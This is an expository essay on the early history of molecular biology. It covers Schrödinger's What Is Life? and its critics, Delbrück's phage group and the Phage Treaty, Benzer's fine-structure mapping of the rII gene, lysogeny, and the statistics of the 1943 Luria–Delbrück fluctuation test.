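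The formula also predicts that warming flies by 10 degrees will multiply their genes' mutation rate by about exp(10*W*/*kT*²). Near room temperature this factor is 2.7 when *W*/*kT* is 30, and 5.3 when it is 50. Warmth should therefore, counterintuitively, affect stable genes more than unstable ones, and experiments on flies had found this. Mutation rates under X-rays should differ less between stable and unstable genes, because one ionisation releases about 30 electron-volts, far more than either kind needs to mutate. This also agreed with the observations.

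These results support the idea of a barrier, but they do not show that biologists needed quantum mechanics to think of one. Schrödinger admitted that the argument could start from the facts of chemistry. He brought in quantum mechanics because it explained why molecules are stable at all, and he was confident enough to write that if Delbrück's picture failed, "we would have to give up further attempts". But the formula describes a gene that is not being copied, and the Habsburg gene had passed through many cell divisions. Nicholson points out that the gene's survival depends heavily on proteins that correct copying errors. These proteins reduce the error rate from about one in 10,000 DNA bases to about one in a billion.

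### The aperiodic crystal and the code-script

Schrödinger called the gene an aperiodic crystal. To a physicist, a molecule and a crystal are much alike, since the same kind of bond holds both together. But an ordinary crystal such as salt repeats one small pattern in every direction. Schrödinger compared it to wallpaper, and compared the gene to a Raphael tapestry, in which no part simply repeats another. According to the accepted view at the time, DNA was too repetitive to fit this description, and Schrödinger supposed that genes were probably protein.

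A structure that does not repeat can take a great many forms even if it is small. Dots and dashes in groups of up to four can form 30 signs in Morse code. Twenty-five symbols, five each of five kinds, can be arranged in more than 600 trillion ways. Schrödinger therefore thought that the chromosomes could contain a "code-script" for the whole development of an organism. In his view, someone with unlimited powers of calculation could examine the chromosomes in an egg and tell whether it would become a black cock or a speckled hen.

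The code-script is often described as a forecast of the genetic code, the rule by which bases specify amino acids. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* quotes the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, who credits Schrödinger with introducing that idea well before 1953. Nicholson disagrees, and the text supports him. Schrödinger used Morse code only to count combinations. He never proposed a rule for translating one set of symbols into another, and his code was closer to a body of instructions, like a highway code. Nicholson regards it as the forerunner of the "genetic program", a term that Jacob and Monod introduced in 1961 for the idea that genes direct development as a program directs a computer.

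### Order from order, and other laws of physics

In fog and gases, order comes from disorder because the random motions of huge numbers of atoms average out. In a cell, by contrast, one or two copies of a small, highly ordered structure control orderly events on a much larger scale. Schrödinger called this "order from order" and compared it to clockwork. A clock keeps time because its parts are solid and heat at room temperature is too weak to disturb their shape. He thought organisms also depended on a solid, the aperiodic crystal.

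On this basis, Schrödinger suggested that living matter probably involves "other laws of physics" as yet unknown, but not a special force of life. An engineer who knows only steam engines will recognise the copper and iron in an electric motor, and will not suppose that a ghost turns the shaft. But because the parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way, the engineer should expect unfamiliar principles. Delbrück, following Bohr's idea of complementarity, hoped instead to find a point at which mechanical explanation would fail. Schrödinger detested that idea, and in a letter of 1943 he called Bohr's extension of it to other sciences "Kopenhagen twaddle". Nicholson argues from such letters that Schrödinger wrote the book largely to defend determinism in biology and to stop physicists from using quantum uncertainty to explain free will.

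Schrödinger turned aside from genes to ask how an organism avoids decay. According to the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards disorder, which physicists measure by entropy:

entropy = *k* log *D*

where *D* is the amount of disorder. An organism is not isolated. It takes in well-ordered food and gives off heat and waste, and in doing so it increases the entropy of its surroundings by more than it lowers its own. Schrödinger wrote that it feeds on "negative entropy", since minus the entropy equals *k* log (1/*D*), a measure of order. The phrase became famous, but the explanation was not new. The physical chemist Frederick Donnan, who later helped Schrödinger find a publisher, had given much the same account in 1928.

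### The critics

The harshest verdicts came in 1987, the centenary of Schrödinger's birth. Perutz, the chemist who worked out the structure of haemoglobin, wrote that "what was true in his book was not original", and that most of what was original was already known to be false. He admired the 1935 paper and thought the book's main merit was publicising it. Perutz was right that the idea of the gene as a molecule was not original. It came from Delbrück, and before him from Muller, whose work Schrödinger had studied but did not cite. Perutz's criticism was less fair to the idea of the code-script. Others had believed that genes direct development, but according to Nicholson, Schrödinger was the first to describe them as a code.

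Pauling said the book had contributed nothing to the understanding of life and called its thermodynamics "vague and superficial". He thought Schrödinger should have used free energy, which accounts for both energy and entropy and measures how much work a system can do. The physicist Francis Simon had made a similar complaint in the 1940s. Coal and the oxygen needed to burn it are also highly ordered in the physicist's sense, but nobody can live on coal. Schrödinger had made fun of restaurant menus that listed the energy in each dish, but he conceded in a note added to the book that Simon was right and the energy mattered.

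The biologist Sydney Brenner, who worked with Crick on the genetic code, found a deeper mistake. Schrödinger had written that chromosomes are "architect's plan and builder's craft" in one. Brenner objected that they contain only a description of the builder. DNA alone in a test tube makes nothing. A cell uses its existing proteins to read its DNA, and follows the DNA to make more of those proteins. Brenner preferred the account of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s described a machine that could reproduce itself because it had both instructions and a separate mechanism to carry them out and copy them. The distinction matters because much of molecular biology consisted of finding that mechanism. "On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure" (1935) had been more careful than Schrödinger here. It questioned whether genes start development directly, and attributed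 that role to the cell as a whole.

Delbrück reviewed the book in 1945 and noticed that Schrödinger had abandoned a problem he himself had raised. The early chapters present random motion as a huge obstacle to understanding the cell. The later ones explain how a gene resists it, but not how enzymes and the rest of the cell work reliably enough to carry out the gene's instructions.

### Recruits and ideas

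The book attracted people to the field. Watson read it in Chicago in 1946, when he was mainly interested in birds, and said that it made him want to study the gene. Crick wrote in 1965 that it had drawn in people "who might otherwise not have entered biology at all". Wilkins thought that it appealed to physicists because Schrödinger wrote as a physicist, and that a chemist's account of large molecules would not have had the same effect.

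Most scientists' statements that the book influenced them date from the 1960s or later. Abir-Am argued in 1985 that molecular biologists were using Schrödinger's name to give their new science prestige, which was safe because he had died in 1961 and could not object. But Crick had written to Schrödinger on 12 August 1953, a few months after he and Watson published the double helix. He said they had been discussing how they entered the field and found that "we had both been influenced by your little book" (quoted in *Schrödinger’s What is Life?*). The letter was private and preceded their fame, so they cannot have made up the story later to suit the field's reputation. Still, it was a polite letter to an eminent man, and it concerns why they took up the subject, not how they found the structure. Their first paper on the double helix cites six works, none by Schrödinger.

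Other evidence from the 1940s shows how widely people read the book. By 1948 it had received at least 65 reviews, including some by Muller, J. B. S. Haldane and other leading biologists. In 1946 Gamow organised a conference in Washington on the physics of living matter, attended by Bohr, von Neumann and Szilard. Delbrück opened it by saying that Schrödinger's book had brought them together. But wide readership is weak evidence that the book led people to change careers. Nobody knows how many physicists moved into biology because of *What Is Life?*, and those who credited it, such as Wilkins, often had other reasons.

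It is harder to show that the book supplied ideas that researchers used. Keller concluded in 1990 that it had offered no research suggestions that proved useful. *The power of theory in the life sciences* disagrees, arguing that Schrödinger provided no new data but profoundly affected later experiments by limiting what a gene could be. The best evidence that the book influenced ideas comes from Monod. In unpublished lecture notes from 1958, he credited Schrödinger with emphasising the stability and rigidity of large molecules. Elsewhere in his notes, he wrote that the cell's apparatus for making proteins seemed to work like a clock and not statistically, and put Schrödinger's name beside the remark. Nicholson concludes that the book helped persuade molecular biologists to think of the cell as a precise machine, a view he considers mistaken because many proteins are flexible and meet their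 partners by chance. His claim about the book's influence is convincing for Monod but less certain for the field as a whole, because chemists such as Pauling had independently taught biologists to explain what proteins do by their exact shapes.

The experiments that established molecular biology began before Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* came out in December 1944. Avery's group had published its work on DNA earlier that year. Delbrück had been working on phages since the late 1930s, although Schrödinger did not know that Delbrück had given up flies. *What Is Life?* described no experiment that a newcomer could do. The physicist Seymour Benzer said that the book had turned him towards biology in about 1946, but he found his experiments in Delbrück's phage group.

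## The phage group and its choice of the simplest organism

Delbrück went to Caltech in 1937 to study the genetics of flies and soon gave up. He recalled that in the papers of Morgan's group "every genotype was about a mile long" (quoted in Genes to Genomes). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought flies were too complex for studying how living things reproduce, the question he cared about most. After missing a seminar on phages by Emory Ellis, a cancer researcher in the same department, he went to ask Ellis what it had been about.

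Ellis had isolated a phage from Los Angeles sewage and was studying it with very simple equipment. He showed Delbrück some growth curves, and by Ellis's account Delbrück's first words were "I don't believe it." But Delbrück, according to Hayes, remembered being overjoyed at the chance to do simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology" and asking to join in.

### Counting viruses by eye

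Phages are too small to see with a light microscope, but an experimenter can count them with the naked eye. The experimenter spreads a diluted sample over a dish of jelly with many bacteria, which grow overnight into a cloudy layer. Wherever a phage lands, it infects a bacterium, which bursts and releases new phages that infect its neighbours. After several cycles, the phages have cleared a round spot about a millimetre across, called a plaque. If a sample diluted ten million times gives 80 plaques, the undiluted sample contained at least 800 million phages.

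Counting phage by the plaques they form works only if a single phage is enough to start a plaque. Ellis and Delbrück found that the number of plaques was proportional to the concentration of phage. By the reasoning Zimmer had applied to radiation and mutations, this meant that one phage was enough.

Not every phage makes a plaque, however, so Ellis and Delbrück used the statistics of random sampling to find out how many do. Suppose an experimenter divides a very dilute suspension of phage among many small tubes of bacteria. If 37 per cent of the tubes escape infection, there must be an average of one active phage per tube, because at that average chance leaves a fraction e⁻¹ of the tubes empty. By comparing an average found this way with a plaque count, Ellis and Delbrück found that about 40 per cent of their phages formed plaques.

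The host, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, was just as convenient. It grows overnight in cheap broth, and a millilitre can hold hundreds of millions of cells. A fly takes about ten days to produce a new generation, compared with half an hour for a phage. Researchers also have to examine fly offspring one by one, but they can find one unusual phage among millions in a single dish by using bacteria that only the unusual kind can infect.

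### One-step growth

In an ordinary culture, rounds of infection soon overlap, because the first phages to emerge infect new bacteria before other cells have burst. Ellis and Delbrück wanted to observe a single round. *The Growth of Bacteriophage* (1939) describes how, and *Dos and Don'ts of Bacteriophage One-Step Growth* (2025), a guide to the technique, reprints their procedure.

Ellis and Delbrück mixed phages with bacteria at 200 million cells per cubic centimetre and waited ten minutes, by which time more than 90 per cent of the phages had attached themselves to a cell. Then they diluted the mixture 10,000-fold. Infections already under way continued, but phages released later would have very few bacteria to attack. The rate of attachment is proportional to the concentration of bacteria, so a free phage now had only about one chance in a thousand of attaching in the next half hour. When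 the first cells began to burst, they diluted the culture another tenfold. They took samples throughout and counted the plaques.

At 37 °C the plaque count stayed level for about half an hour. Phages could be multiplying inside the cells, but an infected bacterium on a dish bursts in one place and makes one plaque, however many phages it contains. Then the count rose steeply, because cells were bursting in the tube before sampling and each released phage could make its own plaque. Once all the infected cells had burst, the count levelled off.

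The time before the rise is the latent period. The burst size is the average number of phages that an infected cell releases, calculated by dividing the final count by the initial one. If a sample gives 50 plaques at first and 3,000 at the end, the burst size is 60, which is about what Ellis and Delbrück found. Strictly, the final count needs a correction for the free phages that fail to make plaques. The dilution is also important. *Dos and Don'ts* reports that researchers still often omit it, and so measure several overlapping rounds of infection as if they were one.

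An average shows little about single cells, so Ellis and Delbrück diluted an infected culture until most samples contained no infected bacteria. With an average of 0.2 infected bacteria per sample, chance leaves 82 per cent of the samples with none, 16 per cent with one, and fewer than 2 per cent with two or more. Almost every sample that yields phages therefore shows the output of one cell. Some cells released only a few phages and others about 200.

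Ellis and Delbrück also varied the temperature and the number of phages infecting each bacterium. At 25 °C the latent period doubled to about an hour, in step with the slower division of the bacteria, but the burst size did not change. Infecting each bacterium with about four phages instead of one changed neither the latent period nor the burst size. If phages copied themselves freely, using the bacterium only as a source of nutrients, four should have produced new phages sooner than one, or produced more of them. The bacterium seemed to control both the latent period and the burst size, which fitted badly with Delbrück's assumption in 1937 that the host merely fed and sheltered the virus.

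D'Herelle had already done similar experiments, and the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet had anticipated the measurement of single bursts. But Burnet moved to other subjects, and Martin Schlesinger, the other leading phage researcher of the 1930s, died in 1936. Neither left students to continue the work. Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year with Delbrück, whose most important contribution at this stage may have been to continue working on phage.

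### The Phage Treaty

Delbrück met Luria at the end of 1940, and the following summer they did their first experiments together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis, joined them in 1943. Delbrück described the three as two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society", because he and Luria were citizens of countries at war with the United States and Hershey liked to be left alone.

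At first, researchers in different laboratories could not easily compare results, because most used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, and the results depend heavily on both. Subedi and Barr (2021), in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, found that the burst size of one phage, T4, was about 190 in strain B of *E. coli* and 109 in strain K-12. If two laboratories had reported those numbers in 1940, each for its own phage and bacterium, nobody could have told whether the results conflicted.

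In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the Phage Treaty. Its members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7 (T for "type"), all of which infect *E. coli* strain B, and to grow them under standard conditions, normally in nutrient broth at 37 °C. Researchers now had to explain any difference between two laboratories' results. They could also pool materials. If someone in Nashville found a mutant of T2, someone in St Louis could cross it with another mutant of T2, which would have been impossible with two unrelated phages.

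Some of the benefit was luck, because the seven phages had nothing in common except that they killed the same bacterium, yet T2, T4 and T6 turned out to be close relatives, with DNA more than 96 per cent alike. A finding about one often applied to all three. The odd-numbered phages differ greatly from one another and received less attention. T1 was the least studied, probably because it survives drying and often destroys laboratory cultures, according to *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS*. Subedi and Barr had sealed ampoules of T1 from 1972 and decided not to open them.

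A shared standard is useful only if it stays the same. Subedi and Barr compared T4 from one of the 1972 ampoules with stocks that laboratories in Australia and the United States had kept growing. In a genome of about 169,000 base pairs, one stock had 8 differences from the ampoule phage and the other had 13. They found no difference in how the phages grew.

### The course and the network

The treaty depended on persuasion, and newcomers had to learn the methods. In 1945 Delbrück began a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, which ran every year for 26 years. He was the main teacher for the first three. The laboratory's director, the geneticist Milislav Demerec, had switched from studying flies to studying bacteria and phages, and he accommodated the course.

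Students did the experiments themselves. According to Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, this helped laboratories around the world to adopt the new methods, and published manuals spread the teaching further. Delbrück intended the course for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists. Applicants for the first course took a test to prove their "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers", and also had to know some calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The arithmetic mattered because a phage experiment consists largely of dilutions, and a mistake in one can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

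Leo Szilard took the course in 1947 and then sent others. Karl Gordon Lark (2015) recalled that when he asked Szilard for a job, Szilard told him to spend the summer taking either this course or the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel's in California instead. Lark wrote to ask Demerec for work to cover the tuition. Demerec had none to offer, but passed the application to Mark Adams, who by then ran the course and accepted him. According to the foreword to Adams's book *Bacteriophages*, Adams had taken the course in its second year and taught almost every summer afterwards. By the mid-1950s the laboratory also offered a course on bacterial genetics (Long Island Biological Association, *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory*, 1956).

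About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became established researchers on phages or bacterial genetics. Well over 400 people took the course over its 26 years. The group itself was small for a long time. Only eight people attended its first annual meeting, in Nashville in 1947. About a decade later, the foreword to *Bacteriophages* put the number of people doing basic research on phages at about 100.

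The sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied how these people were connected. Hayes, citing Mullins, reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. Physicists therefore had a larger place in this group than in molecular biology as a whole. Mullins used the phage group to develop a general account of how new specialties form. In this account, a few scattered people with the same problem begin to correspond, then gather around a leader and train students, who finally disperse and found groups of their own. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most such groups fail, and the outcome depends on whether they have a research programme. The phage group had an unusually definite programme, which was to explain how one particle becomes a hundred or more in half an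 hour. But Mullins chose a group that was already famous, so it is hard to know whether a less successful one would have looked any different at the start.

Members told one another about their work before publishing it, an openness Delbrück said he had copied from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. They also criticised one another bluntly. Delbrück was known for greeting new results with "I don't believe a word of it", and would tell speakers that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard. George Streisinger, who was told this himself, still wrote of the group's great affection for Delbrück. Seymour Benzer recalled that members much preferred doing experiments to writing them up, so Delbrück took them to Caltech's marine station and shut them in for three days to write. They harshly criticised each other's drafts while Delbrück's wife, Manny, typed, and everyone left with a finished paper.

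This gave Delbrück's opinion a great deal of weight. The biologist Gunther Stent, a member of the group, wrote that "What will Max think of it?" had become the central question for molecular biologists. Hayes, an admirer, says that Delbrück was often wrong in his scientific judgement, though always the first to admit it. His criticism protected the group from careless experiments but was a less reliable guide to which problems mattered.

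### Benzer's map of a gene

Seymour Benzer had trained as a physicist and worked on semiconductors before joining Delbrück at Caltech in 1949. He spent time at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and then returned to Purdue University in Indiana. The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed what followed in *Reconceiving the Gene* (2006).

Geneticists had usually pictured genes as beads on a string. Crossing over could separate two beads but could not cut through one, and a bead mutated as a whole. The geneticist Guido Pontecorvo had pointed out that the stretch of a chromosome that performs a function need not be the smallest piece that can mutate, or the smallest that crossing over can separate. Testing this required detecting crossing over between two mutations inside the same gene. Such exchanges are rarer the closer together the mutations lie, so the test might require millions of offspring.

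In 1954 Benzer found a way to examine that many. Certain mutants of T4, called rII mutants, make unusually large plaques on strain B. Benzer noticed that they make none on another strain, which he called K. Normal T4 grows on both. He could therefore infect strain B with two different rII mutants at once, let them multiply, and spread the offspring on K. If an exchange had occurred between the two mutations, one of the products would have neither mutation and would make a plaque, while the other offspring would make none.

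If the offspring would make 100 million plaques on B, where all of them can grow, and 10,000 on K, then the normal phages are 0.01 per cent of the total. Each exchange also produces a phage with both mutations, which cannot grow on K, so the frequency of recombination is twice that, or 0.02 per cent. Benzer could in principle detect one normal phage in 100 million, but a mutant sometimes changes back to normal by itself, so he also had to spread each parent on K separately and count the plaques that appeared without any cross.

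Benzer found that mutations inside the rII region recombined readily. This showed that the gene was divisible and let him arrange the mutations in a line, as Morgan's students had arranged whole genes. Some pairs never recombined. Among those that did, the lowest frequency was about 0.02 per cent, although he could have detected much lower frequencies. This suggests that he had come close to the smallest possible distance between mutations. Benzer assumed that T4's genetic map covered about 80,000 base pairs and estimated that mutations in neighbouring base pairs would recombine in about 0.01 per cent of offspring. His closest mutations would then lie about two base pairs apart, or about four using the modern figure of 169,000. Both estimates assume that exchanges are equally likely everywhere along the DNA, which is only roughly true.

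Crossing every mutant with every other soon became impractical, since 2,000 mutants would require about two million crosses. Benzer avoided this by using mutants that had lost a whole stretch of the region. When one of these was crossed with a phage carrying another mutation, they could produce normal offspring only if that mutation lay outside the missing stretch, because otherwise neither parent had a good copy of that part. A few crosses with well-chosen deletions were enough to place a new mutation in a short segment, and only mutants in the same segment then had to be crossed with each other. Benzer also used the deletions to test the map's shape. In 1959 he reported that the overlaps among 145 of them were all consistent with a single unbranched line, as expected if the gene was a length of DNA.

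Benzer also needed to know whether the region was one gene or several, so he infected K with two mutants together. If each lacked a different function, each could supply what the other was missing, and both would multiply. This test divided the mutants into two groups, at opposite ends of the map. Benzer called each unit of function a cistron, which most biologists now call a gene. By 1961 he had mapped more than 1,600 spontaneous mutations to about 250 sites. The mutations were very unevenly spread, with over 500 at one site.

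Benzer's work shows the advantages of phage most clearly. The question came from genetics, but he treated it as a physicist might treat the resolving power of an instrument, and only an organism that could easily produce billions of offspring could have provided the resolution. Others in the field followed him from T2 to T4, as *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* recounts. His map gave the order of the mutations but did not identify any bases.

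### What the agreed phages left out

rII mutants cannot grow in Benzer's strain K because its cells carry a dormant phage called lambda. The Phage Treaty covered neither strain K nor lambda.

In a dormant infection, called lysogeny, the phage enters a bacterium without destroying it, and its genes are copied along with the cell's own each time the cell divides. Generations later, a descendant may burst and release phages. All seven T phages kill the cells they infect. That was part of their attraction, because the growth curve is clean only if every infected cell bursts. But a researcher who kept to the treaty would never come across lysogeny. Delbrück doubted that lysogeny existed and suspected that reports of it came from contaminated cultures.

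Researchers at the Pasteur Institute took lysogeny more seriously. Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman had studied it there from before the war until the Nazis deported them. Their son Elie later worked with Delbrück at Caltech. André Lwoff, who headed the laboratory, had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and eagerly absorbed its ideas, but did not begin work on lysogeny until about 1949. He put a single bacterium in a drop of fluid, waited for it to divide, removed one of the daughters, and repeated this. After 19 divisions no phage had appeared in the fluid, yet the bacteria could still produce phages. Contamination could not explain this ability, since there were no free phages to reinfect the cells. Occasionally a cell burst and released many phages at once. In 1950 Lwoff and two colleagues found that a small dose of ultraviolet light made nearly all the cells in a culture burst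 within about an hour.

Something in the cell had to be keeping the phage's genes inactive until the light interfered. François Jacob and Elie Wollman investigated what it was, and the answer contributed to Jacob and Monod's 1961 account of how cells switch genes on and off. One of the most important results in the study of phages and bacteria therefore came partly from a phenomenon that the American group had ignored. The treaty itself does not deserve much blame, since seven phages were plenty for a handful of people. The mistake was to doubt a behavior seen in other phages because these seven did not show it.

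The neglect of biochemistry was more deliberate. Delbrück never studied chemistry as a student. Luria later admitted that the two of them had reacted against biochemistry, perhaps without quite knowing it, and had not much cared whether genes were protein or nucleic acid. They wanted to work out the rules of heredity from what went into a cell and what came out. They could show this way that phages mutate and recombine, and Luria and Delbrück's 1943 fluctuation test required nothing more, but they could not find out what happened inside the cell. In a 1946 lecture Delbrück said that their first aim should be to count the phages inside a cell at any given moment, and that all their attempts had failed.

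Doermann later counted the phages inside infected cells by breaking the cells open before they burst on their own. Active phages appeared after about 12 minutes, and their number then rose by about the same amount each minute. If phages had copied themselves whole, their number would have doubled repeatedly. The steady rise looked more like assembly from parts, and researchers needed chemistry to identify the parts. Hershey and Martha Chase turned to chemistry in 1952, using radioactive labels.

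Some phage researchers did use chemistry. *Viruses 1950*, a conference volume edited by Delbruck (1950), includes contributions from the biochemists Frank Putnam, Lloyd Kozloff and Earl Evans, as well as from Benzer, Luria, Stent and Watson. In 1952 Gerard Wyatt and Seymour Cohen found that the DNA of T2, T4 and T6 contains a modified form of cytosine instead of ordinary cytosine. This let biochemists distinguish phage DNA from bacterial DNA and follow the production of phage DNA. It also showed that the group's favourite phages were not typical in every respect.

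Delbrück made fun of his own early confidence in the same 1946 lecture. He described an imaginary young physicist who sees one virus become a hundred in twenty minutes and thinks the process is simple enough to explain in a few months. After eight years, the physicist has to admit that it may take a few decades and a few dozen other people. By his 1949 essay, Delbrück doubted that phages were a simple case of reproduction, and he was right. The phage T4 has nearly 300 genes and depends on the bacterium's machinery to turn them into protein.

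## The fluctuation test of Luria and Delbrück

When phages attack a culture of sensitive bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within a few hours. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants remain resistant to that phage for many generations, even if they are never exposed to it again. In 1943 Luria and Delbrück found a way to tell whether the phage had made the survivors resistant or had only killed the others.

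### Why the survivors could not settle the question

D'Herelle and many others believed that contact with the phage caused the resistance. Gratia and Burnet thought that a few bacteria had mutated beforehand. The disagreement extended to bacterial heredity in general. Bacteria exposed to a poison also seemed to acquire resistance and pass it on. Geneticists had already rejected the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in plants and animals. In his introduction to a 2001 reprint of the 1943 paper, Robert Robbins quotes two eminent biologists who disagreed about bacteria. Julian Huxley held that they had no genes in the usual sense, while Theodosius Dobzhansky thought ordinary mutation and selection could explain most of their changes.

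In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück explained why this simple question was still open. Researchers could recognise a resistant bacterium only by exposing it to phage. Any survivor would have resistant offspring whichever explanation was right, so testing the survivors again could not show whether they had been resistant before exposure.

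The two explanations make different predictions about a survivor's relatives. If the resistance came from an earlier mutation, the survivor's close relatives have probably inherited it too. If every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact, the survivors should be scattered at random through the family tree. Resistant bacteria were much too rare for anyone to check this by testing small families cell by cell. Luria instead tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria in a growing culture rose over time, as it should if new mutants keep appearing while the descendants of earlier ones multiply. His results varied greatly from day to day.

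In January 1943, soon after moving to Indiana University, Luria watched colleagues play a slot machine at a faculty dance. Most plays returned nothing and a few returned a great deal, and he thought mutations might produce the same pattern. He described the experiment to Delbrück in a letter of 20 January, quoted in Carr's *Origins of the Luria–Delbrück Experiment* (2026). Delbrück replied four days later that the problem needed a written theory and he had started on one. His manuscript arrived on 3 February, according to Memorial University's page on the 1943 paper.

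A footnote to the published paper reads "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Luria, a physician, also had the idea of comparing the fluctuations, and Delbrück, a physicist, worked out what the test should show.

### What each explanation predicts

In the fluctuation test, an experimenter starts many separate cultures, each from a few phage-sensitive bacteria, grows them to the same size, and spreads each on a dish covered with phage. Every resistant bacterium grows into a visible colony.

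If the phage causes resistance, each of several hundred million bacteria has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to the others. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. With a mean of 25, the typical deviation is √25, or 5, and nearly all the cultures should have between 10 and 40 survivors.

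If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of resistant bacteria depends mostly on when those mutations happened. Robbins gives an example with 64 bacteria, of which 12 are resistant and belong to two families, one of eight and one of four. If an experimenter mixes the bacteria and divides them into eight groups, the mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group and the variance is also about 1.5. If the experimenter groups them by ancestry instead, one group contains eight resistant bacteria, another contains four and the rest contain none. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

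The same effect is far stronger in a real culture. Let *M* be the average number of mutations in the last round of cell division. One round earlier there were half as many cells, so there were *M*/2 mutations on average, but each has since produced two resistant bacteria. In general, *k* rounds before the last, there were *M*/2ᵏ mutations on average, each of which has produced 2ᵏ resistant bacteria. Every round therefore adds the same amount, *M*, to the mean number of resistant bacteria.

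The variance behaves differently. The number of mutations in each round follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance is *M*/2ᵏ. Multiplying a count by 2ᵏ multiplies its variance by the square of that, so the round adds *M* × 2ᵏ. Each earlier round adds twice as much variance as the one after it. Over *g* rounds,

mean = *gM*

variance = (2ᵍ − 1)*M*

After ten rounds the variance is about 100 times the mean. After 21 rounds, roughly the number in Luria's cultures, it is about 100,000 times the mean. Delbrück treated growth as continuous, which gives the same pattern.

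Experimenters are unlikely to observe the full ratio, because most of it comes from mutations in the first few rounds, when there are so few cells that a mutation almost never happens. Similarly, a gambler who plays a fair slot machine a hundred times will probably miss the largest jackpot and get back less than the true average. Delbrück allowed for this by leaving out all mutations before the time when one would be expected in the whole set of cultures. This made the variance he predicted smaller, but it was still far above the mean.

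### The counts

Luria first checked that his method of counting did not itself produce large fluctuations. He took ten samples from one culture and found between 13 and 26 resistant colonies in each, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15. Two more tests gave means of 51.4 and 3.3, with variances of 27 and 3.8. The variance of 27 is low for a mean of 51.4, but with only ten samples a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

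The number of resistant bacteria varied widely between the separate cultures. In experiment 23, Luria grew 87 cultures of 0.2 cubic centimetres and plated each one in full. The mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture, and the variance was 6,431. The table compares his counts with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean.

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Cultures observed | Cultures expected if phage causes resistance |
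|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2–10 | 17 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 5 |
| 21–50 | 7 | 82 |
| 51–200 | 7 | 0 |
| 201–500 | 4 | 0 |

The cultures with no survivors are as strong evidence against induced resistance as the jackpots. Luria found 29 of these empty cultures. If resistance were induced, with a mean of 28.6 survivors per culture, the chance that any one culture had none would be e⁻²⁸·⁶, less than one in a trillion.

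Delbrück's calculation from the mutation theory matched the counts well for small numbers of survivors, but there were more very large families than it predicted. He had predicted a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 1.5 times the mean, and the real figure was 2.8 times. In experiment 22, with 100 cultures, it was 7.8 times, mainly because a single culture supplied about four-fifths of all the colonies.

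### Two estimates of the mutation rate

Luria and Delbrück also used the experiment to measure how often bacteria mutate, although nobody could see the mutations happen. A culture has no resistant bacteria only if no mutation has occurred in it. If mutations occur at random, with an average of *m* per culture, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of the cultures will have none. In experiment 23 this fraction was 29/87, or one third, so *m* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Ellis and Delbrück had used the same reasoning to count phages from the share of tubes that escaped infection.

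The number of mutations in a culture equals the mutation rate multiplied by the increase in the number of bacteria. Each culture had grown from at most a few hundred bacteria to 2.4 × 10⁸, so the rate was

1.10 / (2.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁹

per bacterium per unit of time (Luria and Delbrück gave 4.7 × 10⁻⁹). Their unit was slightly longer than one division. Per division, the rate comes to about one mutation in 300 million.

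The first method used only the proportion of cultures without resistant bacteria and ignored the other counts. Luria and Delbrück's second method used the average number of resistant bacteria and allowed for early mutations in the same way Delbrück had when predicting the variance. It gave an average mutation rate of 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ over ten experiments, about five times the first estimate.

Luria and Delbrück traced the gap to the oversized families. The first method records only whether a culture has any resistant bacteria, so a culture with 400 counts the same as a culture with one. In the second method, it adds 400 times as much to the total. *The origin of mutants* (1988), by Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller, gives the chance that a culture contains at least *j* mutants as roughly *m*/*j* when *j* is large. If *m* was really 1.10, there was about an even chance of finding one culture with more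 than 200 mutants among the 87, but Luria found four.

Luria and Delbrück suggested that bacteria might mutate more often while growing fast, which would favour early mutations and large families. They also considered whether resistance might appear only some generations after the mutation. They thought this unlikely because a delay would make cultures with a single resistant bacterium rare, and they had found 17. But Cairns and colleagues report that resistance to phage does take several generations to appear. A delay would hide the most recent mutations, so more cultures would seem to have no resistant bacteria and the first estimate would be too low. That would help to explain the gap, but it would not explain the 17 cultures with a single resistant bacterium.

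### Better mathematics and a direct demonstration

Delbrück had calculated the distribution only for up to nine resistant bacteria, and he had assumed that all the cells divide at once, which made families of exactly two, four or eight too common. In *The distribution of the numbers of mutants in bacterial populations* (1949), Douglas Lea and Charles Coulson derived the whole distribution and assumed that mutants divide at random times. They also published tables for finding the mutation rate from a set of parallel cultures. They described Luria and Delbrück's conclusions as "largely qualitative", which is fair, since the 1943 paper showed that one theory fitted much better than the other but did not measure how well it fitted. Lea had planned experiments to test the new distribution, but he died in June 1947, a few days after finishing the manuscript.

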